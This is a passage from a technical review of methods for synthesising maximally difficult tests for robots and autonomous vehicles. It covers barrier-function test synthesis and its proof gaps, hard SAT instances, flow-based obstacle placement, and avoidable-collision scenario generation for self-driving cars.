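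They build this function by giving every cell a value. The goal is worth 10, the obstacle −10, and every other cell the average of the cells that the five commands lead to. These values have a simple interpretation. If the robot wandered at random, the value of its cell would be ten times the chance of reaching the goal before the obstacle, minus ten times the chance of the reverse. Moving the obstacle therefore changes the values across the whole map. (Akella and colleagues then adjust the goal and obstacle cells slightly, to 10.1 and −10.1.)

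If the obstacle is on the goal, the equations have no solution, because one cell cannot have a value of both 10 and −10. Akella and colleagues set every value to zero in this case, so no command can increase the robot's value and *M* is zero. *M* cannot be negative in any test that starts with the robot off the obstacle, because staying put is always safe and leaves the value unchanged. Putting the obstacle on the goal therefore gives the lowest possible score, and the synthesiser did this in all three plotted cases.

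The same calculation is small enough to do by hand on a floor of three by three cells, with the robot in the bottom-left corner and the goal in the top-right:

| Obstacle's cell | Value of robot's cell | Best value it can safely move to | Gain, *M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot | −10.10 | −3.33 | 6.77 |
| Directly right of the robot | −6.55 | −3.10 | 3.45 |
| Directly below the goal | −4.12 | −2.94 | 1.18 |
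| Centre | −7.14 | −7.14 | 0 |
| On the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This almost reverses the earlier ranking. An obstacle on the robot is now the easiest test, because the robot can step off it and gain a lot of value.

A score of zero still does not prove that the task is impossible. The centre position ties with the impossible one at zero, even though the robot can walk around the edge and reach the goal in four moves, as quickly as on an empty floor. They tie because the two cells next to the corner have the same value here, and the corner's value is their average. *M* depends on how steeply the values rise around the robot, which is not the same as how hard the goal is to reach.

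### Looking several steps ahead

To test the grid robot over a longer horizon of *N* steps, the tester considers every sequence of *N* commands and computes how much the best safe sequence would increase the goal's barrier function. With five commands, there are 25 two-step sequences but almost ten million ten-step sequences, and the tester has to consider them for each obstacle position.

The safety condition in this version has a gap. In the 2023 preprint, a sequence counts as safe if the *final* state is safe:

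*h*(*x* after *N* steps, *d*) ≥ 0

The condition does not cover the states in between. Suppose the robot, the obstacle and the goal are in three neighbouring cells, in that order from left to right, and *N* is two. Moving right twice takes the robot through the obstacle and onto the goal. The condition allows this sequence because the last cell is safe, so the test appears easy. Akella and colleagues extend their one-step argument by treating *N* small steps as one large step, and the one-step method checks only where a step ends. This probably causes the gap. Akella uses the same condition in his thesis.

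This error makes some tests look easier than they are, so the tester may pass over an obstacle that would block the robot. The tester can easily correct it by requiring *h* ≥ 0 after every step, which still leaves a finite number of sequences to check. The 2020 simulations, which looked two steps ahead, did impose the barrier condition at both steps.

### Keeping the obstacle off the robot

Without restrictions, the method for continuous motion tends to produce useless tests. Akella and colleagues tried it on the small wheeled robot in the two-metre room, from 1,000 random starting states. Every time, the synthesiser reached the lowest possible value of *M*, −5, which they had chosen to stand for "no safe command". In the solutions they plot, the obstacle is on top of the robot.

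With the paper's numbers, an obstacle leaves this robot without a safe command only if its centre is within about 16 to 17.5 centimetres of the robot's. This region covers roughly 2% of the floor, so a random guess would rarely find it, and the optimiser clearly worked. But the robot must stay at least 17.5 centimetres from the obstacle's centre, so it is already in violation at the start of every one of these tests, and they reveal nothing about its controller. In a further 1,000 trials on the grid, the optimiser also found the lowest score each time.

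Akella and colleagues call such solutions trivial and exclude them by replacing the fixed test set *D* with a restricted set **D**(*x*, *t*) that can change with the robot's state and the time. The tester solves the same minimax problem over the tests allowed at that state and time. In the 2020 simulations, the only restriction was that the obstacle's computed position had to be at least 17.5 centimetres from the robot.

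The hardest test now depends largely on the choice of restriction. If the obstacle's centre in the first example must stay at least 0.3 metres from the robot, the tester will place the obstacle directly in front of the robot and right up against it, where *M* is zero. If the minimum is 0.5 metres, the tester's best position for the obstacle is half a metre ahead, where *M* is 0.16. Neither rule guarantees that the robot can reach its goal, so the tester has to check that separately.

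### Tests in simulation and on a real robot

In 2020, Akella and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots from the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech that researchers can use remotely. They began with 20 recordings of a robot reaching its goal while avoiding an obstacle. A linear program then used the recordings to choose a weighted mix of candidate barrier functions. It made the mix as positive as possible over the recordings while keeping the goal function non-negative at the end of each one and the safety function non-negative throughout. Akella and colleagues note that their theorem no longer guarantees the result, because these functions are only estimates.

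A second robot then acted as the obstacle in 20 tests, driving towards the position that the synthesiser computed. The robot under test crashed in 7 of them and took longer to reach its goal in the others. On a scale of closeness to the obstacle, where 1 means a crash, the recordings all scored around 0.7 and the tests all scored above 0.8.

These tests were clearly harder than the recorded runs, but the comparison is weak because Akella and colleagues used only successful runs, which could not include a crash. The results also do not show how often the robot would have crashed if the second robot had moved at random, or whether the second robot sometimes drove into it.

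The 2023 preprint adds a test on hardware. A four-legged robot had to cross an area of 5 by 5 metres to a goal while staying at least 0.3 metres from the centres of two other robots that tried to block its way. Akella and colleagues divided the area into one-metre cells and allowed the blocking robots to stand only at the corners of the cell the four-legged robot occupied. They computed the worst corners for each cell beforehand, and the blocking robots drove from one corner to the next as the four-legged robot advanced.

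About 20 seconds into both runs of the experiment, the four-legged robot tried to cut a corner between cells as a blocking robot moved to that corner, and it briefly came too close. It quickly recovered and continued. It cut corners again later, once in one run and twice in the other, but kept a safe distance each time.

This is the best evidence that the method can expose a real weakness, although it comes from only two runs of the same set-up. The computed positions led to a failure, which Akella and colleagues attribute to the robot's slow reaction to the moving obstacle. Their model *M* doesn't include this delay. It represents the robot as a point that can change direction instantly and move at up to 5 metres per second along each axis.

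## What do proofs that a hardest test exists establish?

Akella and colleagues describe their tests as provably the most difficult ones for the system's current state. This could mean any of three things about a test *d*:

- **existence**: at least one allowed test has the lowest value of *M*, the fastest progress that any safe command permits;
- **optimality**: this particular *d* has the lowest value;
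- **hardness for the system**: the system under test, with its own controller, does badly on *d*.

The theorems are meant to show that a hardest test exists, but their conditions are slightly too weak to guarantee it. Whether a generated test is optimal also depends on whether the search software finds the true minimum. The theorems don't establish that the test is hard for the system, because *M* leaves out the controller.

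The paper's vocabulary makes these claims easy to confuse. Under the formal definition, a test is "realizable" if the minimisation problem has a solution in *D*, although the word suggests a test that engineers could set up on a real floor or that the robot could pass. An obstacle on top of the robot is therefore realizable. "Maximally difficult" also suggests more than it means. The test synthesiser is defined as the rule that picks the minimiser of *M*, so its output minimises *M* whenever a minimiser exists.

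### From existence to optimality

A lowest value can exist without the tester finding it. In the earlier point-robot example, an obstacle one metre behind the robot does not slow it down, so *M* is 1, and small shifts of the obstacle leave *M* at 1. A search that moves the obstacle only when a small shift lowers *M* would stop there and miss the position half a metre ahead of the robot, where *M* is 0.16.

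A tester can confirm that a test is optimal by computing *M* for every test, if there are few enough, or by comparing the result with a value that no test can beat. In the trials with the small wheeled robot, the optimiser always reached the score for "no safe command". That is the lowest possible score, so those tests were optimal. But if the tester bans arrangements that leave no safe command, the lowest possible score is usually unknown, and the tester needs another lower bound.

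Even a confirmed minimum may be an easy test for the actual system, because *M* does not account for the deadline or sensor faults. To show that a test is hard for a system, the tester has to run the system or prove something about its controller.

### How the existence proof works

The proof for continuous motion assumes that the sets of states and tests are compact, which for lists of numbers means they are bounded and include their edges. It also assumes that the commands form a bounded region with flat sides, such as a box of speed limits, and that the barrier functions and their slopes are continuous.

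Compactness matters because a function can approach a lowest value without reaching it. For example, the numbers greater than 0 and up to 1 have no smallest member, but adding 0 to the set supplies one. By a standard theorem, a continuous function on a compact set always attains its minimum. This would guarantee that a hardest test exists if *M* were continuous in *d*. However, *M* may not be continuous, because it is a maximum over the safe commands, and the set of safe commands changes with *d*.

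Akella and colleagues split the proof into two cases. If some test leaves the robot with no safe command, that test has the lowest possible score by definition, so a minimiser exists. If every test leaves at least one safe command, the argument has four steps:

1. For a fixed state and test, the linear program for the best safe command is to maximise *c*(*d*)·*u* subject to the command limits *Au* ≤ *b* and the barrier conditions *C*(*d*)*u* ≤ *k*(*d*). (Any part of the progress that does not depend on *u* is left out to keep the notation short.)
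2. Linear-programming duality replaces these constraints with penalties. Each constraint gets a multiplier, a non-negative number that measures how much the best progress would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. The value of the linear program is then

   min over λ, μ ≥ 0 of max over *u* of [*c*(*d*)·*u* − λ·(*Au* − *b*) − μ·(*C*(*d*)*u* − *k*(*d*))]

3. The tester's choice of *d* and the choice of multipliers combine into one minimisation. The expression in brackets is continuous, and the set of commands no longer depends on *d*.
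4. The multipliers can be arbitrarily large, so their set is not yet compact. Akella and colleagues argue that the multipliers are finite for each *d* and therefore stay below some common bound. With that bound, the set is compact and a minimum exists.

When the set of tests is finite, none of this is needed to show that a hardest test exists, because a finite list of numbers always has a smallest member. This argument applies to both the robot on the grid and the experiment with the four-legged robot.

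### The gap in the continuous case

Step 4 is mistaken. Akella and colleagues argue that unbounded multipliers would make the linear program unsolvable for some test. But the multipliers can grow without limit along a sequence of tests even if every linear program in the sequence, and the one at its limit, has a solution. Similarly, 1/*d* is finite for every positive *d* but exceeds any bound as *d* approaches zero.

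A robot on a line provides a counterexample. It stands at *x* = 0, its goal is at *x* = 1, and its command *u* is a velocity between −1 and 1. Progress is simply *u*. The tester chooses *d* between 0 and 0.5, and the safety function is

*h*(*x*, *d*) = *d*² − *dx* = *d*(*d* − *x*)

For a positive *d*, this function describes a wall at position *d* that the robot must not pass. At *d* = 0 the function is zero everywhere, so every position counts as safe. With α(*h*) = *h*, the barrier condition at *x* = 0 is −*du* ≥ −*d*². If *d* is positive, this means *u* ≤ *d*, so *M* = *d*. If *d* is zero, the condition is 0 ≥ 0, which every command satisfies, so *M* = 1.

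| Wall position, *d* | Fastest safe progress, *M* | Multiplier for the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Moving the wall closer always makes the test harder, until the wall reaches the robot and vanishes. The scores approach zero, but no test scores exactly zero, so there is no hardest test. The example still meets every condition of the theorem, and standing still is a safe command in all these tests.

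The vanishing wall is artificial, but *M* can also jump with ordinary obstacles. Suppose the point robot from the earlier example touches two round obstacles of radius 0.3 metres, centred directly to its left and right as it faces the goal. It can move forward between them at full speed, so *M* is 1. If both obstacles shift even slightly forward while still touching the robot, any forward movement takes it into one of them, and *M* drops to 0. *M* is therefore not continuous, although a lowest value still exists among these arrangements because the shifted obstacles attain it.

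The theorem holds if every test leaves a *strictly* safe command, meaning one that satisfies each barrier condition by some margin. For any test *d*, mixing a little of the strictly safe command into the best safe command gives up very little progress. Because the conditions are linear in *u*, the mixture is also strictly safe, so it remains safe if the tester changes *d* very slightly. *M* therefore cannot drop suddenly when the tester moves away from *d*, which guarantees that *M* has a minimum on a compact set.

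In the counterexample, the extra condition fails only at *d* = 0, where every command satisfies the barrier condition with equality. If the wall must stay at least 0.01 from the robot, the extra condition holds and the hardest test is *d* = 0.01.

A robot that can stop meets the condition whenever the tester keeps every obstacle clear of it, because standing still is then strictly safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its tester would have to check the condition separately.

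The mistake does not affect the reported experiments. All the trials with the wheeled robot ended in arrangements with no safe command, where the proof is correct, and the other experiments used finite sets of tests. But Akella and colleagues reuse the argument for tests that alter the robot's motors or friction and for restricted test sets in continuous motion, and Akella repeats it in his thesis. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Akella and colleagues still write that the method can "provably identify realizable and maximally difficult tests". Abstracts rarely list technical conditions, so the published proof may still contain the repair.

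In practice, a missing minimum matters little to the tester, because a wall at *d* = 0.001 has a score within 0.001 of the unattainable limit. A search that stops at an easy test is a much bigger problem.

### Can the tester guarantee a failure?

Akella and colleagues (2020) aim for a stronger result, about the outcome of a whole run. Their main theorem describes tests designed to make the system either miss its goal or break a safety rule.

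For a single goal, part of this argument is sound. Suppose that throughout the run, the test leaves the robot some safe commands, but none of them make progress toward the goal. Then the robot's goal function never rises, so the robot never reaches the goal. This holds for every controller that satisfies the barrier conditions, including the one under test.

The guarantee is weaker if the tester can always find an arrangement with no safe command. The proof then shows that the robot's safety margin falls below any positive number, but not that it ever becomes negative. Akella and colleagues therefore say that the tests *attempt* to force a safety violation.

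They then extend the theorem to tasks with several goals, of which the robot has to reach only one. The tester adds up the rates of progress towards all the goals and minimises the largest sum that a safe command can achieve. The proof relies on the fact that if the sum is zero or negative, at least one of the rates must be too. This is correct, but the robot fails this task only if it misses *every* goal.

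Suppose a robot starts at *x* = 0 on a line and can succeed by reaching either +1 or −1. If it moves at velocity *u*, its rates of progress are *u* towards +1 and −*u* towards −1. The sum is always zero, even when the robot drives right at full speed and reaches a goal in one second. The sum also does not help the tester choose an obstacle, because an obstacle that blocks the way to the right-hand goal gets the same score as one that is far from both goals, provided that each leaves the robot a safe command.

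The tester can fix this by minimising the largest of the rates instead of their sum. If the largest rate is never positive, the robot gets no closer to any goal. The calculation remains easy because it requires only one linear program for each goal. The mistake does not affect the 2020 simulations, in which each robot had one goal, or the 2023 method, which allows only one.

### Grouse and Gauss

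These theorems concern what any safe controller could do. Some results in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, instead concern a given algorithm. They show that a tester can use the algorithm's code to construct problems that it gets wrong.

*Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) retells a story by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo that illustrates what such a tester needs. Professor Grouse wants to humiliate his pupil Gauss with problems that Gauss cannot solve. An impossible problem would not embarrass Gauss, and neither would one that Grouse cannot solve himself. So Grouse has to produce a hard problem together with a solution that Gauss can check.

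The standard example of such a problem is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a formula that combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether some assignment of values makes the formula true. In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which efficient algorithms can verify a "yes" answer when given a solution, such as an assignment that makes a SAT formula true. SAT is one of the hardest problems in NP, so if P differs from NP, every efficient SAT algorithm gives wrong answers for some formulas. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

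This only shows that mistakes exist. They might be so rare that Grouse could never find one. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case…*, showed that Grouse can use Gauss's own algorithm to look for them.

### How an algorithm can reveal its own mistakes

Let *B* be an efficient algorithm that answers "yes" or "no" to any formula. Gutfreund and colleagues first build a second algorithm, *S*, which checks each "yes" from *B* by using *B* to search for a solution. If *B* answers "no" to a formula, so does *S*. If *B* answers "yes", *S* sets the first variable to false and then to true, and runs *B* on each of the two simpler formulas. *S* picks one for which *B* answers "yes" and repeats the step with the next variable, until every variable has a value.

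*B* may contradict itself along the way. Suppose it answers "yes" to

(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or not *b*)

If *a* is false, this formula reduces to "*b*", and if *a* is true, it reduces to "not *b*". A formula has a solution exactly when at least one of its two simpler versions does, so if *B* answers "no" to both, it must be wrong about at least one of the three formulas. Here both "no" answers are clearly wrong, but with thousands of variables there may be no practical way to tell which answer is wrong.

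*S* can also reach a complete assignment that is not a solution. In that case, *B* has answered "yes" to a formula that is plainly false. *S* answers "yes" only after checking a solution, so its "yes" is always correct.

The next step is to write a formula about the algorithm itself. For a chosen length *n*, let φ*n* state:

"There is a satisfiable formula of length *n* for which *S* does not answer 'yes'."

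Because *B* is efficient, so is *S*, and a standard theorem lets the tester express this statement as a SAT formula of manageable length. Suppose that the statement is true. The tester runs *S* on φ*n*, with one of three results:

- **A contradiction.** The tester obtains up to three formulas, and *B* is wrong about at least one of them.
- **"No".** *B* also answered "no" to φ*n*, so φ*n* is itself a formula that *B* gets wrong.
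- **"Yes", with a solution.** The solution contains a satisfiable formula *x* for which *S* does not answer "yes". The tester runs *S* on *x*. Either *S* answers "no", which means that *B* wrongly rejected *x*, or it finds a contradiction.

In every case, the tester obtains at most three formulas, and *B* is wrong about at least one.

If P differs from NP, φ*n* is true for infinitely many lengths, but not necessarily for every length. This matters only if the answer to φ*n* is "no". A contradiction or a solution to φ*n* always exposes a mistake, but a "no" may be correct, because there may be no such formula of length *n*.

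To turn the result into a source of test problems, Gutfreund and colleagues collect up to six candidate formulas of the same length and pick one at random. For infinitely many lengths, *B* gets the chosen formula wrong with probability at least one in six. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, they also prove a failure rate of at least 3% for algorithms that use random numbers. So no efficient algorithm can do well on every source of SAT problems that a computer can generate efficiently.

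Grouse still cannot humiliate Gauss with this method. He has a short list of formulas and knows that Gauss is wrong about one of them, but he may not know which one or what the right answer is.

### Producing the solution as well

Bogdanov and colleagues closed this gap for algorithms that search for solutions. Such an algorithm, *A*, either returns a satisfying assignment or reports that it found none. Their procedure outputs a formula on which *A* fails, together with an assignment that satisfies the formula. Anyone can check the result by running *A* on the formula and substituting the assignment into it.

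The procedure uses a formula Φ*n*, which encodes the claim that *A* fails on some satisfiable formula whose length lies in a range up to *n*. If *A* solves Φ*n*, the procedure succeeds, because the solution contains a formula on which *A* fails and an assignment that satisfies that formula.

The difficult case is an algorithm *A* that solves none of these formulas beyond a certain length. Since P differs from NP, *A* must fail on some satisfiable formula, so some Φ*j* is also satisfiable. *A* fails on Φ*j* too, which makes Φ*j* an example of the failure that a longer formula, Φ*n*, describes. A solution to Φ*n* can therefore consist of Φ*j* and a solution to Φ*j*, which can in turn consist of a still shorter formula and its solution. A procedure can repeat this step until it reaches a formula short enough to solve by trying every possibility, then build solutions to all the longer ones, although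 *A* can solve none of them. The range of lengths in Φ*n* ensures that the procedure always finds a suitable shorter formula.

Like the earlier method, this one succeeds for infinitely many lengths but not necessarily for all. When it succeeds, it provides stronger evidence than a low value of *M*, because it shows that the formula has a solution and that the algorithm under test misses it.

### One set of problems for every algorithm

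Both constructions produce problems for one particular algorithm. A different algorithm might solve them easily, so they don't provide a common benchmark.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend their method to all search algorithms that run within a fixed time limit. They build a combined program that runs the first *i* programs on a standard list of all programs, stops each one at the time limit, and returns the first solution any of them finds. If the combined program fails to solve a satisfiable formula, so does every program in it. As *i* grows, the combined program eventually includes any given algorithm.

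Grouse needs more time to generate these problems than Gauss is allowed for solving them. This is acceptable for a test but not for ordinary cryptography, where a user must be able to quickly create a problem that an attacker cannot solve even with much more time.

In a review of the subject, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam get a stronger result from a stronger assumption, that some NP problems are hard on average and not just in rare cases. Under this assumption, a single efficient generator can produce statements that are all true but whose proofs no efficient algorithm can find. The generator does not necessarily have the proofs either, so this is still not enough for Grouse.

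### What carries over to testing machines

The constructions for SAT show that a test can be proved hard for a particular system, but the tester needs the algorithm's full code, not just black-box access, because φ*n* has to describe how the algorithm works. Applying the constructions to a robot would also require an exact mathematical description of its sensors and motors.

Even for pure software, this would take a lot of computation. If an algorithm takes *n*³ steps, a formula about its behaviour on inputs of 100 symbols has to describe a computation of at least a million steps, and the algorithm then has to process that formula many times. The theorems also guarantee success only for infinitely many input lengths, so they do not guarantee that the tester will find a mistake at any particular length that matters in practice.

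## How can a tester rule out tests that nothing could pass?

The SAT procedure of Bogdanov and colleagues supplies a solution with each hard formula, which proves that the formula can be satisfied. Testers of robots and cars need a similar safeguard. Without one, a search that counts only failures tends to produce impossible tests, such as sealed rooms and last-second collisions, because these are often the easiest failures to create.

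As with Test A in the warehouse, a tester learns nothing about the system from these failures. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a robot has a planning fault. On a fair test, a sound robot fails 10% of the time and a faulty one fails 80% of the time. If the robot fails, the chance of a fault rises to about 89%. In a sealed room, sound and faulty robots both fail every time, so a failure leaves the chance of a fault at 50%.

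Impossible tests can also come from the wording of a requirement. *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis*, a thesis chapter adapted from the 2024 paper by Graebener and colleagues, describes an attempt to place obstacles with a standard synthesis method. The formula required, roughly, that if the robot reaches its goal, it also passes through a chosen place. The method returned a layout in which the robot could not reach the goal. This satisfied the formula because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is never met.

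Akella and colleagues banned certain tests to keep the obstacle off the robot, but such bans remove only the impossible tests that the tester has thought of. Scoring tests by regret gives every impossible test a zero but requires an estimate of the best achievable score. Two other approaches account for solvability as they generate tests. One places obstacles so that a route to the goal always remains, and the other looks for crashes that a competent driver would have avoided.

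### Leading the robot through a hidden difficulty

Graebener and colleagues model the system as a graph. Each node is a state, such as a cell on a floor plan, and each edge is a move, some of which the tester can block. The system has to get from a start S to a goal T without breaking its rules. The tester adds a test objective, which names a demanding situation I and stays hidden from the system. The blocked edges must satisfy three conditions:

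- every run that reaches T passes through I first;
- the system always has some way left to reach T;
- as many separate routes as possible stay open.

The last condition makes the test least restrictive. Graebener and colleagues want the system to make its own decisions, including bad ones, and a robot with only one way forward has little to decide. Such a test would score as harder on measures that equate difficulty with having few safe options. In this method, the difficulty comes from I, which a person chooses, and the algorithm otherwise restricts the system as little as possible.

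They call this setting semi-cooperative because the system and the tester both aim for T, but the system has no reason to go near I. Bloem and colleagues' method instead starts from a description of possible faults and produces a test that exposes such a fault if the system has it. Graebener and colleagues argue that these descriptions become unmanageable for faults that involve many outputs at once.

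A small graph shows how the blocking works. It has eight one-way edges: S→a, S→b, a→T, a→I, b→I, I→T, I→c and c→T. Only the route S→a→T avoids I, so blocking either of its edges forces every run through I.

| Blocked edges | Can a run avoid I? | Separate routes to T |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 2 |
| a→T | no | 2 |
| S→a | no | 1 |
| S→a and S→b | no | 0 (impossible test) |

The tester counts separate routes, meaning routes that share no edge, by finding the largest possible flow from S to T when each edge can carry at most one unit. With a→T blocked, there are two such routes, S→a→I→T and S→b→I→c→T, which both pass through I but share no edge. With S→a blocked, only one edge leads out of S, so the count is one.

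### Choosing the blocks

For larger graphs, Graebener and colleagues find the blocks with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which every formula is linear and some variables must be whole numbers. For each edge *e*, *d*(*e*) is 1 if the tester blocks the edge and 0 otherwise, and *f*(*e*) is the flow along it. The program maximises

*F* − (1/|*E*|) Σ *d*(*e*)

where *F* is the total flow from S to T and |*E*| is the number of edges. The second term discourages unnecessary blocks but is too small to justify giving up a route.

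The constraint *d*(*e*) + *f*(*e*) ≤ 1 stops any flow along a blocked edge. To close the routes around I, the program gives every other node *v* a label μ(*v*) between 0 and 1, with

μ(S) − μ(T) ≥ 1 and *d*(*u*→*v*) ≥ μ(*u*) − μ(*v*)

for each edge *u*→*v* that does not touch I. The first condition forces S to have label 1 and T to have label 0. Any route that avoids I must therefore include an edge where the label drops. On that edge *d* must be greater than 0, and since it can only be 0 or 1, the tester blocks the edge.

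In the small graph, label 1 for node a means blocking a→T, and label 0 means blocking S→a. The scores are 2 − 1/8 = 1.875 and 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, so the program blocks a→T.

A precursor, *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (2021), used routes that share no edge. In a later version, Graebener and colleagues set up the problem as a minimax game between the tester and a system looking for a route around I. That version was slow, and even its best solution could leave such a route open. In the thesis chapter, the linear program was about a thousand times faster on two examples. Any solution that meets the linear program's constraints closes every route around I. The tester can therefore stop the solver early and still have a valid test, though only an optimal solution is certain to be least restrictive.

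### Keeping track of what the robot has done

Whether the tester should block a passage may depend on what the robot did earlier. Suppose the test objective is to visit two places, I1 and I2, in either order. A robot that arrives at the last passage before the goal may have visited both, one or neither, and the tester should let it through only if it has visited both.

An automaton, a simple abstract machine, can keep this record by changing state when the robot completes part of an objective. Graebener and colleagues combine the automaton with the map into a product graph, in which each node pairs a place with an automaton state. In one example from the thesis chapter, six places and eight automaton states give 48 pairs, of which the robot can reach 20. Blocking an edge of this graph amounts to a rule such as "close this passage if the robot has visited I2 but not I1".

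The product graph creates a new risk of unfair tests. Suppose the only door to the goal opens once the robot has visited I. The tester's graph contains a route to the goal, but the robot doesn't know the rule and sees only a sealed room. The program therefore checks separately from the robot's point of view. For each memory state, and each place where the robot could enter that state, there must be a route to the goal with all the blocks for that state in place.

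### Walls, doors and a second robot

A static obstacle blocks the same passage in every memory state, so one obstacle can block many edges in the product graph. In a refuelling test, the robot had to reach its goal without running out of fuel. The hidden objective was to bring it into the lower part of the room with less than two units of fuel left. The program blocked 199 edges, equivalent to closing eight passages in both directions.

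In another test, a four-legged robot had to fetch a toy beaver from a corridor and bring it back to a laboratory with two doors. The hidden objective was to make the robot visit both doors. No fixed set of obstacles can guarantee this while leaving the task possible, so the computed test let the robot leave through either door, then closed the door it had used before it returned.

A second robot can also do the blocking, but it has to reach the right place in time. The program first proposes a set of blocks, and a second tool looks for movements that would produce them. If none exist, the program excludes that proposal and tries again. For one maze, it excluded eight proposals. In the resulting hardware run, the robot under test visited I2 first, and the second robot blocked its way to the goal. The robot under test then tried the centre of the maze, met the second robot again, and took the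 lower path through I1 to the goal.

In the chapter's hardware runs, the robot under test completed its task, which shows that real robots can carry out these tests and that the tests are passable. The runs do not show that the method finds more faults than placing obstacles by hand or at random.

### How large a problem can the program solve?

Choosing the best blocks is NP-hard. The proof in the thesis chapter translates a SAT formula into a map. Each clause of the formula joins three variables or negated variables with "or", and the map has one section per clause. Within each section, every variable has its own node on a shortcut that avoids the demanding situation. The tester has to block the shortcut either after the node, which stands for "true", or before it, which stands for "false". The section remains passable only if these choices make the clause true. Because the obstacles are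 static, each variable has the same value in every section. A passable test therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

No method can be efficient in all cases unless P equals NP, but cases of moderate size are manageable. The largest of the named experiments, a simulated sample-collection mission on Mars, had about 13,000 yes-or-no variables. Building its graph took 76 seconds, and finding the optimal blocks took another 47.

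The chapter also reports trials on random grids, in which the solver had ten minutes to find any valid solution. When the hidden objective was to visit up to three places, the solver succeeded in all 20 cases even on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with obstacles that could react to the robot. With a longer specification of three rules of the form "after visiting *p*, visit *q*", the success rate fell from 100% on a grid of 5 by 5 cells to zero on one of 20 by 20. The memory for this task had 68 states, so the product graph was far larger than the map.

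### Crashes that the car could have avoided

In tests of self-driving cars, the tester usually controls another vehicle, and a search program can make that vehicle swerve so late that nobody could brake in time. Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) proposed an early solution in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested an industrial path planner that scores each possible path by a weighted sum of factors such as danger and harsh acceleration, then picks the path with the lowest total. They call a crash avoidable if the same planner, with different weights, gets through the same scenario safely.

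The usual industrial practice was to search for a crash first and then for weights that prevent it. This sometimes found no avoidable crashes, because the first search picked crashes too severe for any weights to prevent. Searching for the scenario and the weights together found more avoidable crashes.

*Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner* (Calò, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to look for a large difference in danger between the two versions of the planner and a small change in the weights. The new weights are a witness because anyone can run the modified planner and check that it avoids the crash. However, they may be a poor repair, since weights that prevent one crash may not prevent others.

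A crash that no weights prevent may still be the system's fault. *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tran, Riviere and colleagues, 2026) argues against the definition because faulty perception or control can cause a crash, and new weights cannot repair either. The definition also works only for planners of this type.

Later work broadened the range of tests. *A²CoST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) addresses avoidable collisions involving several adversarial vehicles. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues at Waymo) describes tests in which other road users start conflicts that require urgent evasive action.

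### Comparing the car with a reference driver

Another way to judge a crash is to ask what a standard driver would have done. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, refers to a careful and competent human driver. Engineers have built several computer models of such a driver.

In May 2026, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced CARS, a program that generates crashes and checks them against such a driver. It works in four steps:

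1. A classifier scores the surrounding vehicles by 13 measurements, such as distance and closing speed, and picks one as the adversary. It keeps rescoring them and switches if another vehicle ranks first for five steps in a row.
2. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data, generates the adversary's next two seconds of driving. Xiao and colleagues trained it on recorded traffic.
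3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model by rewarding it when the adversary approaches and hits the car under test.
4. A replay repeats each crash with the adversary's path unchanged and the reference driver controlling the speed of the car under test. If the reference driver avoids the crash, CARS attributes it to the system.

The main reference driver reacts after 0.75 seconds, brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared, and cannot steer away from the recorded path. Xiao and colleagues compared CARS with three other generators on scenes from nuScenes, a set of urban driving recordings. In the table, "hard" means that the reference driver had to use almost its maximum braking.

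| Generator | Crashes the reference driver avoids | Number of these | Share of these that are hard | Adversary's time steps with infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARS | 88.7% | 362 | 7.2% | 0.04% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 13 | 46.2% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 121 | 91.7% | 73.08% |
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 30 | 73.3% | 36.39% |

CARS clearly produced more usable crashes than the other generators, though SafeSim's percentage comes from only about 29 crashes. The adversary also worked without retraining when two other research planners controlled the car under test, and 86% to 88% of those crashes were avoidable.

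Xiao and colleagues say their generator targets avoidable crashes, but their formula rewards approach and collision and does not include the reference driver. They use the replay to judge the result afterwards. The high share of avoidable crashes probably comes from the realistic driving that the diffusion model learned. When they gave the model a simpler output, a single bell curve instead of a mixture of eight, the share fell to 45.2% and infeasible motion rose to 27.4%.

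A competent driver could have avoided most of the crashes that CARS finds by braking moderately, so these crashes are good evidence of a fault. However, the planners under test were research models, and CARS might find few such crashes with a better planner.

Xiao and colleagues treat 88.7% as a lower bound on the share of crashes that some controller could have avoided. They reason that if the reference driver avoids a crash by braking, at least one controller can avoid it. But the replay formula subtracts the reference driver's braking from the car's recorded speed, which may already be falling because the system braked. A car that braked at 4 metres per second squared in the original run could slow down at 10 in the replay, above the reference driver's limit of 6. The replay may therefore count some crashes as avoidable when they are not. The bound would hold if the replay capped the total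 deceleration.

### Solvable for whom?

Xiao and colleagues also replayed the same crashes with two other reference models. A Japanese model of a careful driver avoided 79.7% of them, and a model based on formal safety distances avoided 97.1%. All three models avoided the crash in 73.8% of cases, and none did in 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on which model the tester chooses.

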